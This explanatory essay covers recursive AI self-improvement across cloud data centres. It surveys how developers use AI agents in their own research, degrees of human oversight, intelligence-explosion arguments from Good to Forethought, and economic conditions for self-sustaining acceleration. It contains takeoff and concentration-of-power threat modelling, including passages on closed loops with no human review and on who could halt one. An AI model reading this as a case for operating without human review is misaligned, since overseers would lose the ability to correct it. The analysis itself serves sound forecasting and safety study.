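# Recursive self-improvement of AI across cloud data centres: the argument and the evidence

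## What does the claim say?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. It has become a practical question because the companies that develop large AI models now use them for part of their own research and engineering. Some researchers expect the process to bring a very rapid rise in AI capability, which Good called an "intelligence explosion", while others expect the speed-up to fade.

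The process takes place in cloud data centres, buildings that house many thousands of specialised chips connected by a fast network. Companies own these centres or rent computing power in them. An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Because the model is stored as a file, a company can load it onto as many machines as it can pay for, and every copy is as skilled as the original. Nobody can copy a human expert this way, and much of the argument for RSI depends on this difference.

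### One turn of the loop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described how it uses AI to develop AI. Its *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Each cycle of self-improvement includes both.

The process starts with the company running many copies of its current model as agents, programs in which the model reads files and results, decides on a step, runs code, checks the outcome and continues. A person supplies the goal. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, staff chose an open safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the rubric for scoring answers. The agents then proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with other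 agents working in parallel, and tried again. Running a finished model is called "inference", so the computing power that runs these agents is called *inference compute*.

Agents write much of the code that implements promising ideas. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it enters the shared codebase. Experiments follow, because nobody can be sure beforehand that a change to the training method will help. One of Anthropic's regular tests is a small version of this stage. Claude receives code that trains a small model, then repeatedly rewrites and times it to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Work of this kind uses *experimental compute*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts all training that does not directly affect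 the weights of a public product in this category.

The company then combines the changes that survived into a large training run, which produces the successor. The run uses *training compute* and can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Agents help with this step too. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text. Claude tried one environment setting at a time until it isolated the debugging flag that caused the crashes.

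The company can use the successor for research almost as soon as it is ready, often before the public has access to it. Copies of the successor replace the old model's copies on the same chips, and the cycle starts again.

According to Anthropic, people in this loop still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities and assesses their risks, spent eleven weeks examining the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes human researchers who remain in control and use the models largely as research assistants. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, defines terms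 for such arrangements. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite is used to evaluate the changes, while people audit outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

The "self" can mislead, since nothing in the account above requires a model to edit its own weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, meaning that AI facilitates the research that produces AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts both an AI that improves its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system as self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can also run through a combination of agents, humans, automated evaluators and infrastructure. But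 much of what researchers label "self-improvement" falls short of RSI. A model that corrects a mistake in its draft improves the draft, but its weights don't change and it gets no better at building a successor. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed, external standard "bounded self-refinement", and reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement.

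### What can improve, and how to measure it

Chan and colleagues sort the possible improvements into software and hardware. Software includes the training algorithms, which determine how a model learns from examples and feedback, and the data, some of which models now generate. It also includes the code that runs models on chips and the way a company organises its research. Hardware improvements are better chip designs and a larger supply of chips.

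Software improvements take effect much faster than hardware improvements. A better training algorithm can go into the next run, and a faster way of running models frees chips the same day. A better chip design has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that typically last years. For this reason, Chan and colleagues concentrate on a loop that runs through software alone. Chip supply can also grow without an AI researcher, because better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual firms.

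The standard measure of software progress is *algorithmic efficiency*, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method matches last year's model with half the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. *Effective compute* is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that trains with three times the physical compute and twice the efficiency has six times the effective compute. This measure is convenient for forecasting, but it doesn't show how much of a gain came from buying chips and how much from ideas.

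Efficiency measures how few resources a developer needs to reach a level of capability. The level itself is harder to measure, and there are two main measures. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score; Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. At that rate, a model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need far less time.

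Cunningham and colleagues use both measures and warn that both have flaws. They separate "narrow" capabilities, which help in finding better algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which are useful across the economy. RSI requires only the narrow kind to improve, so a general score could miss an acceleration in AI research, or rise for reasons that have little to do with it.

### Four claims under one name

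Writers use "RSI" for claims of very different strength. In a July 2026 research note for METR (2026), two researchers who also co-wrote the economics paper observe that everyone uses the term to mean that models' capabilities feed back into improving models. For some, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, any such feedback is enough. Others require growth at a rising percentage rate, and Anthropic's essay reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor entirely on its own. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark, who co-wrote that essay, distinguishing a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds.

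Four claims need separate names:

| Claim | What it asserts |
| --- | --- |
| AI contribution | AI systems do part of the work of AI research, so better models help to produce the next models. |
| Full automation | AI systems do all the work of AI research, at least as well as human researchers and at no greater cost. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. |
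| Intelligence explosion | AI capability rises very rapidly, with years of progress in months or less; in some economic models it grows without limit in finite time. |

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the reasoning in its plainest form: a company hands coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner; that model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives even sooner. Each "so" marks a separate empirical claim that could be false.

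AI systems may contribute to AI research without ever automating all of it. Better chips have long run better chip-design tools, yet engineers still design chips. The share of research that AI systems do could rise for years and then stop short of the whole if the rest requires an ability that present methods do not produce. Anthropic suggests that the judgement separating a competent researcher from a great one might be such an ability. Under a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law, the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the pace of the whole, so even a small remainder can matter a great deal. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, the project would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic has met a mild case of this, with human review becoming a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. Cunningham and colleagues, who define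 "automatability" by ability and cost, add that slow adoption or regulation could keep people in the work even after AI systems can do it.

Full automation, in turn, does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. Good claimed that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, because good ideas can become harder to find. Suppose that a company's AI researchers double the efficiency of its models in one year, and that the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, the second takes two years and the third takes four, so progress slows even with no humans involved. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress accelerates. *Recursive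 Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise places the transition to self-sustaining acceleration at a stability boundary in the whole research system rather than at a particular level of intelligence. The boundary's position depends, among other things, on how long new models take to enter research and how fast research opportunities run out.

Full automation is not sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration, nor is it strictly necessary. Acceleration could come first, because its definition holds human labour constant but doesn't set it to zero. A company with a fixed staff, each member directing more and better agents every year, could in principle meet the definition while people still chose every research direction.

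Self-sustaining acceleration does not guarantee an intelligence explosion either. It may not last, as in the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI speeds up one part of model training until that part reaches a ceiling or the other parts hold it back. Their example is the efficiency of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If that efficiency is 50 per cent, it can double only once. The acceleration could also stay confined to narrow capabilities, with AI systems getting better rapidly at optimising algorithms but only slowly at most other work. Or it could be general but slow. A pace of progress that rose by 2 per cent a year with inputs held fixed would be self-sustaining acceleration, but for decades it would be too gradual to call an explosion.

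The claim depends on what "explosion" means. Chan and colleagues mean years of advances within months or less, so a tenfold speed-up that lasted six months and then stopped would qualify. In the economics paper, the word means that capability becomes infinite in finite time. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, distinguish explosions in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment from those in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. The researcher David Roodman, projecting a similar equation for world output, remarked that actual output would not reach infinity "but it could be big". An infinity in such a model is a reason to expect large changes, but a poor guide to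 their size.

### Spread over machines, or spread over developers

"Distributed" has two meanings in this debate, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

A single developer can spread its work over many machines and sites. It can run thousands of agents in data centres in different regions, and it can train one model in several data centres at once, which is called *multi-site training*. The improvement still belongs to one organisation, which decides what to train and when to deploy it. According to Chan and colleagues, if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at running costs like today's, the compute of one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Whether this kind of loop can use scattered data centres is mainly an engineering question, because agents working on separate problems need to exchange little, while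 machines training one model have to share updates during the run.

Improvement can also be distributed over many developers, none of which contains the whole loop. One company's model helps to design a chip, a second company trains on that chip, and a third adopts the training method that the second one published. The economists Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in work that Cunningham quotes, model this as an innovation network, in which advances in one research sector raise the rate of innovation in others. In 2018 Paul Christiano made a related contrast between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration spread across the broader economy "or a large firm". The last phrase blurs the two meanings of distributed improvement, because a large firm can spread its work widely and still be a single developer.

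The self-improvement loop may run within a single developer that has agents at ten sites, or across a hundred developers with one site each. The difference affects who could stop it. A developer that runs the whole loop can stop it by halting its own work, but if the loop runs through many developers, the others can continue when one pauses. Anthropic expects that such a pause would mainly change which company is in front.

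## How has the claim been argued?

The argument for an intelligence explosion is about sixty years old, and much of its history consists of writers noticing premises that earlier versions had left unstated. With those premises filled in, it runs roughly like this:

1. Designing AI systems is intellectual work, and AI systems will one day do it as well as human researchers.
2. A developer with one such system can have a great many, because it can copy the model onto every machine it controls.
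3. The additional research yields better AI systems, which soon join the research themselves.
4. Each improvement adds enough research ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.
5. Nothing outside the process, such as a shortage of chips or a law, halts it before the gains become very large.

If all five premises hold, AI capability rises very rapidly. Some writers add that the gains would stay with the project that made them, and conclude that one project would leave the rest of the world behind. People who accept the first three premises still disagree about the others.

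### From Good's paragraph to Bostrom's ratio

Good made his case in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The definition guarantees that the machine can do the design work, but Good gave no reason to think that the improvements would keep coming. Each successor might improve on the last by a smaller margin, so that the series approached a ceiling.

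Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, used the term "seed AI" for a first system able to start the process by improving its own design. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he explained why he expected such a system to break with earlier history. Animals evolved by natural selection but hardly ever changed how it works. Writing and science changed what people know but left the brain largely as it was. Yudkowsky called such an untouched layer a "protected" level. He argued that a self-improving AI would have none, because it would be improving the same system that makes the improvements. He accepted that a weak AI would make no progress, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

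This explains how gains could feed back into the process, but not how strongly. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes that the central question and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k, and the reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding delay is the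 time between having an idea and using a better model to work on the next one.

Yudkowsky described three possible worlds. In a "fizzle", k is below one because results grow only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.908. Adding these to its effort raises the next return only to 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. In a "combustion", k is slightly above one, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", k is far above one. The AI rewrites its software, or obtains far more hardware on clustered servers, and uses the gains without waiting for new chip factories.

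Yudkowsky thought the last of these the most likely, partly because of human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human inventors have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, so an AI might progress faster than the human record suggests. Yudkowsky called the evolutionary comparison heavily oversimplified. He thought it unlikely that steps which were easy for natural selection would be hard for engineers, since engineers, unlike natural selection, can plan. The comparison is still weak evidence about machine learning, because it concerns a single lineage and does not show how soon good ideas for training algorithms run out.

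Yudkowsky's paper also lowers the requirement for starting the process. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so the argument does not seem to need a machine that surpasses people at everything. As an upper bound on the ability required, he proposed the equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and working on many lines of research in parallel. If that system could not build something better than itself, human engineers could not either. He guessed that the process would start well before that point.

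The philosopher Nick Bostrom compressed the argument into a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group, gives it as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. While people do the work, the effort depends little on the system's intelligence. Once the system does most of the work, the effort grows with its intelligence. Suppose for simplicity that effort grows in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows by a fixed percentage in each period. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by only a fixed amount per period, and if it rises faster than that, progress slows even though the effort keeps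 growing. The percentage growth rate increases only if recalcitrance falls.

Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes to days, and he thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. *Superintelligence 6* calls the case for speed weak. The main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, or little resistance to improvement, were one-off gains, such as existing hardware or written material that a new AI could exploit at once. The rest of the case was that optimization power would increase enormously as the project attracted people and the system then improved itself. But this assumes that self-improvement is powerful, which is what the argument set out to show. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is useful for sorting disagreements, but nobody can calculate the speed of a takeoff from it because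 neither term has a unit.

### Davidson's gradual takeoff and Forethought's three loops

Tom Davidson replaced Bostrom's abstract terms with quantities that people can try to estimate. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) summarises his research for the funder Open Philanthropy, most of which uses a framework where AI capability rises continuously with training compute and with work on better algorithms. On this view, AI systems take over a growing share of work and speed up research well before they can do all of it, rather than a single machine crossing Good's threshold.

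A gradual takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay that explains the model for general readers, reports his forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The essay compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still terrifying. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the simulations that Epoch ran for Davidson and a website where readers can enter their own values. Critics can therefore dispute particular numbers, which they could hardly do with Bostrom's ratio. However, Davidson's model assumes continuity, so it would miss a large jump in capability caused by a single discovery.

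Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) then separated the feedback into three loops. Each loop would require AI to take over a particular kind of work completely, and each has its own delay, which limits how fast the feedback can grow, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room for growth in effective compute |
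| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | AI research and engineering | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chip makers and their equipment suppliers | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories, including mining | Years, to build factories | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth |

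Forethought expects the loops to start in this order and to add to one another. The argument could then survive a weak software loop, because better chips could make up the shortfall. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent with the first two loops running and about 90 per cent with all three. In one of its scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows after effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, and the hardware loops later take over at a slower pace.

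Each percentage is the chance of acceleration after AI has taken over all the work in the loop, setting aside obstacles such as regulation and war. The 90 per cent applies to a world in which robots already mine the raw materials and build the factories, and is not an estimate of how likely or how distant that world is. The test for acceleration is whether doubling the inputs to research more than doubles the output, and the evidence on this for software is limited.

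Estimates of the room for growth, which affects how large an explosion could become, are even more speculative. Forethought puts the room for software improvement at roughly twelve factors of ten. It supposes that the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10²⁹ arithmetic operations to train, while a human brain learns with about 10²⁴. Matching the brain's efficiency would account for five of those factors. The other seven come from a very uncertain estimate of how far software could surpass the brain.

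### What the cloud adds

Good wrote about a single machine, but a present-day model is easy to copy, and this is the main support for the second premise. The copies can work in parallel on different problems. When one finds a faster routine or a mistake in an experiment, it can write the result to shared storage, where every other copy can read it. The most useful results go into the code and data for the next model, so all copies of the successor start with them. The company doesn't have to build a separate site for the copies, because the machines that trained the model can run them once training ends.

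The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that within a year or two of February 2026, the effective workforce of each leading American developer will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. Most of these workers would be AI systems running around the clock.

A rough calculation shows how many copies of a model its training cluster could run. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a chip), and marks the figure as speculative. The calculation also assumes that training lasts 100 days, that the model needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token (a word or part of a word), and that each copy produces ten tokens a second.

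- 100 days are 8.64 million seconds, so the machines perform 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second.
- One copy needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 10, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP a second.
- Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 29 million copies.

The number of copies depends heavily on the size of the model. By a common rule of thumb, 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token corresponds to a model that uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. If the model used five times as many, the same machines would run fewer than six million copies.

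For this cluster, 29 million copies is an upper bound. During training, a chip processes many tokens at once and can spend much of its time on arithmetic. A copy writes one token at a time, so the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Running many copies on the same chips recovers some of the lost efficiency, but each copy needs memory for the text it has read so far, which limits how many fit. The company also wants its machines for customers, experiments and the next training run. As an illustration, if writing used the chips a tenth as efficiently as training did, and the company gave research agents a fifth of the machines, the count would drop to about 580,000.

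Running 580,000 copies of a model would not match the work of 580,000 researchers. If a model cannot complete a month-long project, running thousands of copies does not give it that ability. Copies of one model share its blind spots and tend to have the same ideas, so each additional copy adds less. Some work has to happen in sequence, and each promising idea needs experimental compute before anyone knows whether it is right. In Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario, millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. However, copies work around the clock, and a company can choose to run fewer of them at higher speed. The hardware could support 580,000 copies, but what they would achieve also depends on the model's ability and on how well research divides into parallel parts.

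### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who keeps the gains

Hanson accepts that machines may eventually do most mental work better than people and that economic growth could then become much faster, but he doubts there would be a *local* explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces Hanson's description of such an explosion, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture and quickly pull ahead. Hanson asks what would let such a project innovate faster than everyone else combined, when everyone else is also trying to innovate and can buy or copy what works.

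Hanson is doubtful because, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks intelligence consists mainly of having many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. If he is right, no single improvement can raise intelligence as a whole. A project would have to improve hundreds of separate abilities, and keeping each improvement secret would mean giving up the income from selling it.

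Hanson also appealed to history in the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky held that changes in how optimisation itself works drive growth. If so, the largest accelerations should coincide with such changes. Hanson replied that the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar amounts. He attributed farming to accumulated knowledge about plants and animals, and industry, more tentatively, to networks of specialists. He added that being able to rewrite one's own design does not bring the wisdom to rewrite it well. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing, since population and output are only distant effects of how fast knowledge improves.

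Yudkowsky's case for a local explosion starts with the observation that poorer countries often grow faster than richer ones, even though the most advanced country should pull further ahead if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. He argues that this happens because knowledge crosses borders, so countries that are behind can readily adopt what others have discovered. Early humans, by contrast, did leave chimpanzees behind, because their genetic improvements could not spread to chimpanzees. For AI, the outcome would then depend on how easily an improvement moves from one project to another.

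In Yudkowsky's local scenario, a few projects lead, they publish little, and their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to the others. In the global scenario, many projects have similar systems, and selling an innovation pays better than hiding it. He leaned towards the local scenario, mainly because very high returns would produce it whatever the other conditions. If a project seven days ahead reached a stage where a week brought enormous progress, its lead could become insurmountable. Hanson shifted his view somewhat, and the rapid progress of open-source chess programs, which share their improvements, helped persuade him that the global scenario was at least thinkable.

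The AI industry of 2026 has features of each scenario. The leading developers are few and keep much of their research secret, as in the local one. But they are much larger than the tiny team Hanson had in mind, and their models are similar enough for a training method to work at more than one company. How widely the gains spread may also depend on which feedback loop drives progress. Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also needs better chips, the gains would extend to countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needs new factories, China and the Gulf states could be heavily involved.

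Open-weight models allow a partial test, because how far they trail the best closed models indicates how long a leader keeps its advantage. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. For January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points on its capabilities index. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag was six months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

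Open models are probably further behind closed ones than public benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. More recent results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. The gaps between closed developers were smaller. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark are within about three points of one another, which is less than the uncertainty in each score.

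So far, the industry has looked more like what Hanson predicted than what Yudkowsky did. Several companies are tied for the lead, and anyone can download a model as capable as last winter's best. But it is unclear from the figures whether the followers caught up by using the leaders' ideas or by finding their own, and the period they cover did not have the very high returns on which Yudkowsky's prediction depends. On Epoch's stricter test, a lag of six months corresponds to 8 points. If the frontier moved ten times as fast and the followers stayed six months behind, the gap would be 80 points, about two and a half times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. To stay only six months behind, the followers would also have to speed up tenfold, which would be difficult without access to the leader's model or its methods. A company could withhold both by reserving its best model for its own research,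 and Epoch reports that leading closed developers already keep some of their most capable models unreleased.

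## When would the loop sustain itself?

The loop sustains itself if research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Bostrom compared the two in a ratio whose terms had no units. Economists compare them in percentages, which researchers can at least try to measure.

### Elasticity and the Jones equation

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If a bakery that hires 1% more bakers makes 0.6% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.6. For larger changes, a constant elasticity works as an exponent, so doubling the number of bakers multiplies the output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects. If 1% more training makes bakers 0.5% more skilled, and 1% more skill yields 0.6% more bread, then 1% more training yields 0.3% more bread.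 When an input affects an output by two separate routes, the elasticities of the routes add.

The economist Charles Jones published an influential equation for the production of new ideas in 1995. Toby Ord, whose *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines the mathematics of RSI, writes it as follows:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, the elasticity of progress with respect to labour, is at most one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas run out, or "fishing out".

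Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as efficiency rises. If β is one, for example, doubling efficiency halves the rate. The rate holds steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on the elasticity of progress to the level already reached, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation. If it is below one, growth slows. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, so efficiency rises by the same percentage in each period. If it is above one, the percentage itself rises, and the acceleration is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, according to which this elasticity is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues report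 that historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below one, unless some other feedback is at work.

Jones's explanation for past steady growth includes such a feedback. Better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers. This feedback is slow because raising and educating people takes decades. If AI systems can do research, better algorithms add to the research workforce directly.

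### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues build this new route into the equation while keeping training compute fixed. Better algorithms raise AI capability, higher capability raises research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. "Research effort" here is a single quantity that combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The elasticities along the route multiply, and the direct effect of efficiency on further progress, which Jones's equation already contained, is added to the result. Progress accelerates if

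direct effect + (progress to effort × effort to capability × capability to efficiency) > 1

where "progress to effort" stands for the elasticity of progress with respect to effort, and so on. As long as the direct effect is below one, it can be subtracted from both sides, and dividing by what remains on the right gives a product of three factors:

**return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1**

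The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It equals the elasticity of progress to effort divided by (1 − direct effect), or λ ÷ β in Jones's symbols.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.2 and the elasticity of progress to effort is 0.6. The return to research is then 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI systems capable enough to add 1% to research effort, the product of the return and this response is 0.75, and progress slows. If the same gain adds 1.5%, the product is about 1.13, and progress accelerates. AI systems that become much more useful with each improvement can therefore offset a low return to research, while a high return achieves little if a more capable model hardly helps its developers.

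Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of unit does not affect the threshold. If a new scoring system doubled every measured percentage gain in capability, the response of capability to efficiency would double and the response of effort to capability would halve, so their product would stay the same.

The loop above works through more efficient *training*. Cunningham and colleagues also work out a version in which the efficiency of *running* models improves separately. If a model takes less compute to run, the same chips can run more AI researchers. This feedback adds to the main loop, so progress could accelerate even if the main loop alone is too weak to sustain acceleration. Using revenue to buy more chips would add further feedback.

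An industry can also meet the condition when none of its members does. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a "reproduction number", the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain in research ability grows over successive development cycles if this number is above one, and fades if it is below. Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also passes on gains to the other with a strength of 0.4. Either developer alone would see its gains fade, but the pair has a reproduction number of 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1, so their gains would grow. Gains can pass between developers through published methods, shared tools and staff who change employer. A developer could therefore correctly measure its own loop as too weak to sustain itself while the industry as a whole is accelerating.

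### The software-only case

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) analyse the case where computing power stays fixed and AI systems do all the research. They treat research effort as proportional to efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers on the same chips. The last two factors in the condition then multiply to one, so progress accelerates if r is above one.

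The effect on speed follows from the meaning of r, if doubling the effort also doubles the pace of progress (λ = 1):

- Efficiency doubles r times when cumulative research doubles. For efficiency to double once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
- Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
- The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so it gets through the work twice as fast. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

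If the first doubling takes one month, three values of r give these sequences:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 1.00, 1.35, 1.81, 2.44, 3.28 | About 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 1.00, 0.89, 0.79, 0.71, 0.63 | About 6 months |

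At r = 0.7, progress keeps slowing but never stops. It can still be very fast at first, with five doublings (a 32-fold gain) in about ten months. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to a year of progress at today's pace, including the gains from growing hardware and spending. They conclude that halting hardware growth at the point of full automation might not slow AI progress much for the first year.

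Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. They guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two because so many AI systems would join the research at once. This initial jump in speed has a separate cause from r, which determines whether progress speeds up or slows down afterwards. Even without further acceleration, progress could be dramatic. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

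At r = 1, every doubling takes a month, so growth is exponential. No economic force would hold r at exactly 1, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress near this path by putting up barriers when it seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a little over nine months, which no real process can do. The equation gives this result because it treats r as a constant. Each doubling then needs the same multiple of the work already done, however good the software is, so the software can improve without end. But a given set of chips can only do so much with any software, and r has to fall towards zero as the software approaches the chips' limit. Once r drops below one, the doublings start to lengthen again.

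The sequence at r = 1.2 is therefore best read as a forecast of a period of acceleration. How long it lasts depends on how much room for improvement remains. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the limit on improvement lies just above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research. They add that more room is likely to remain if such systems arrive earlier.

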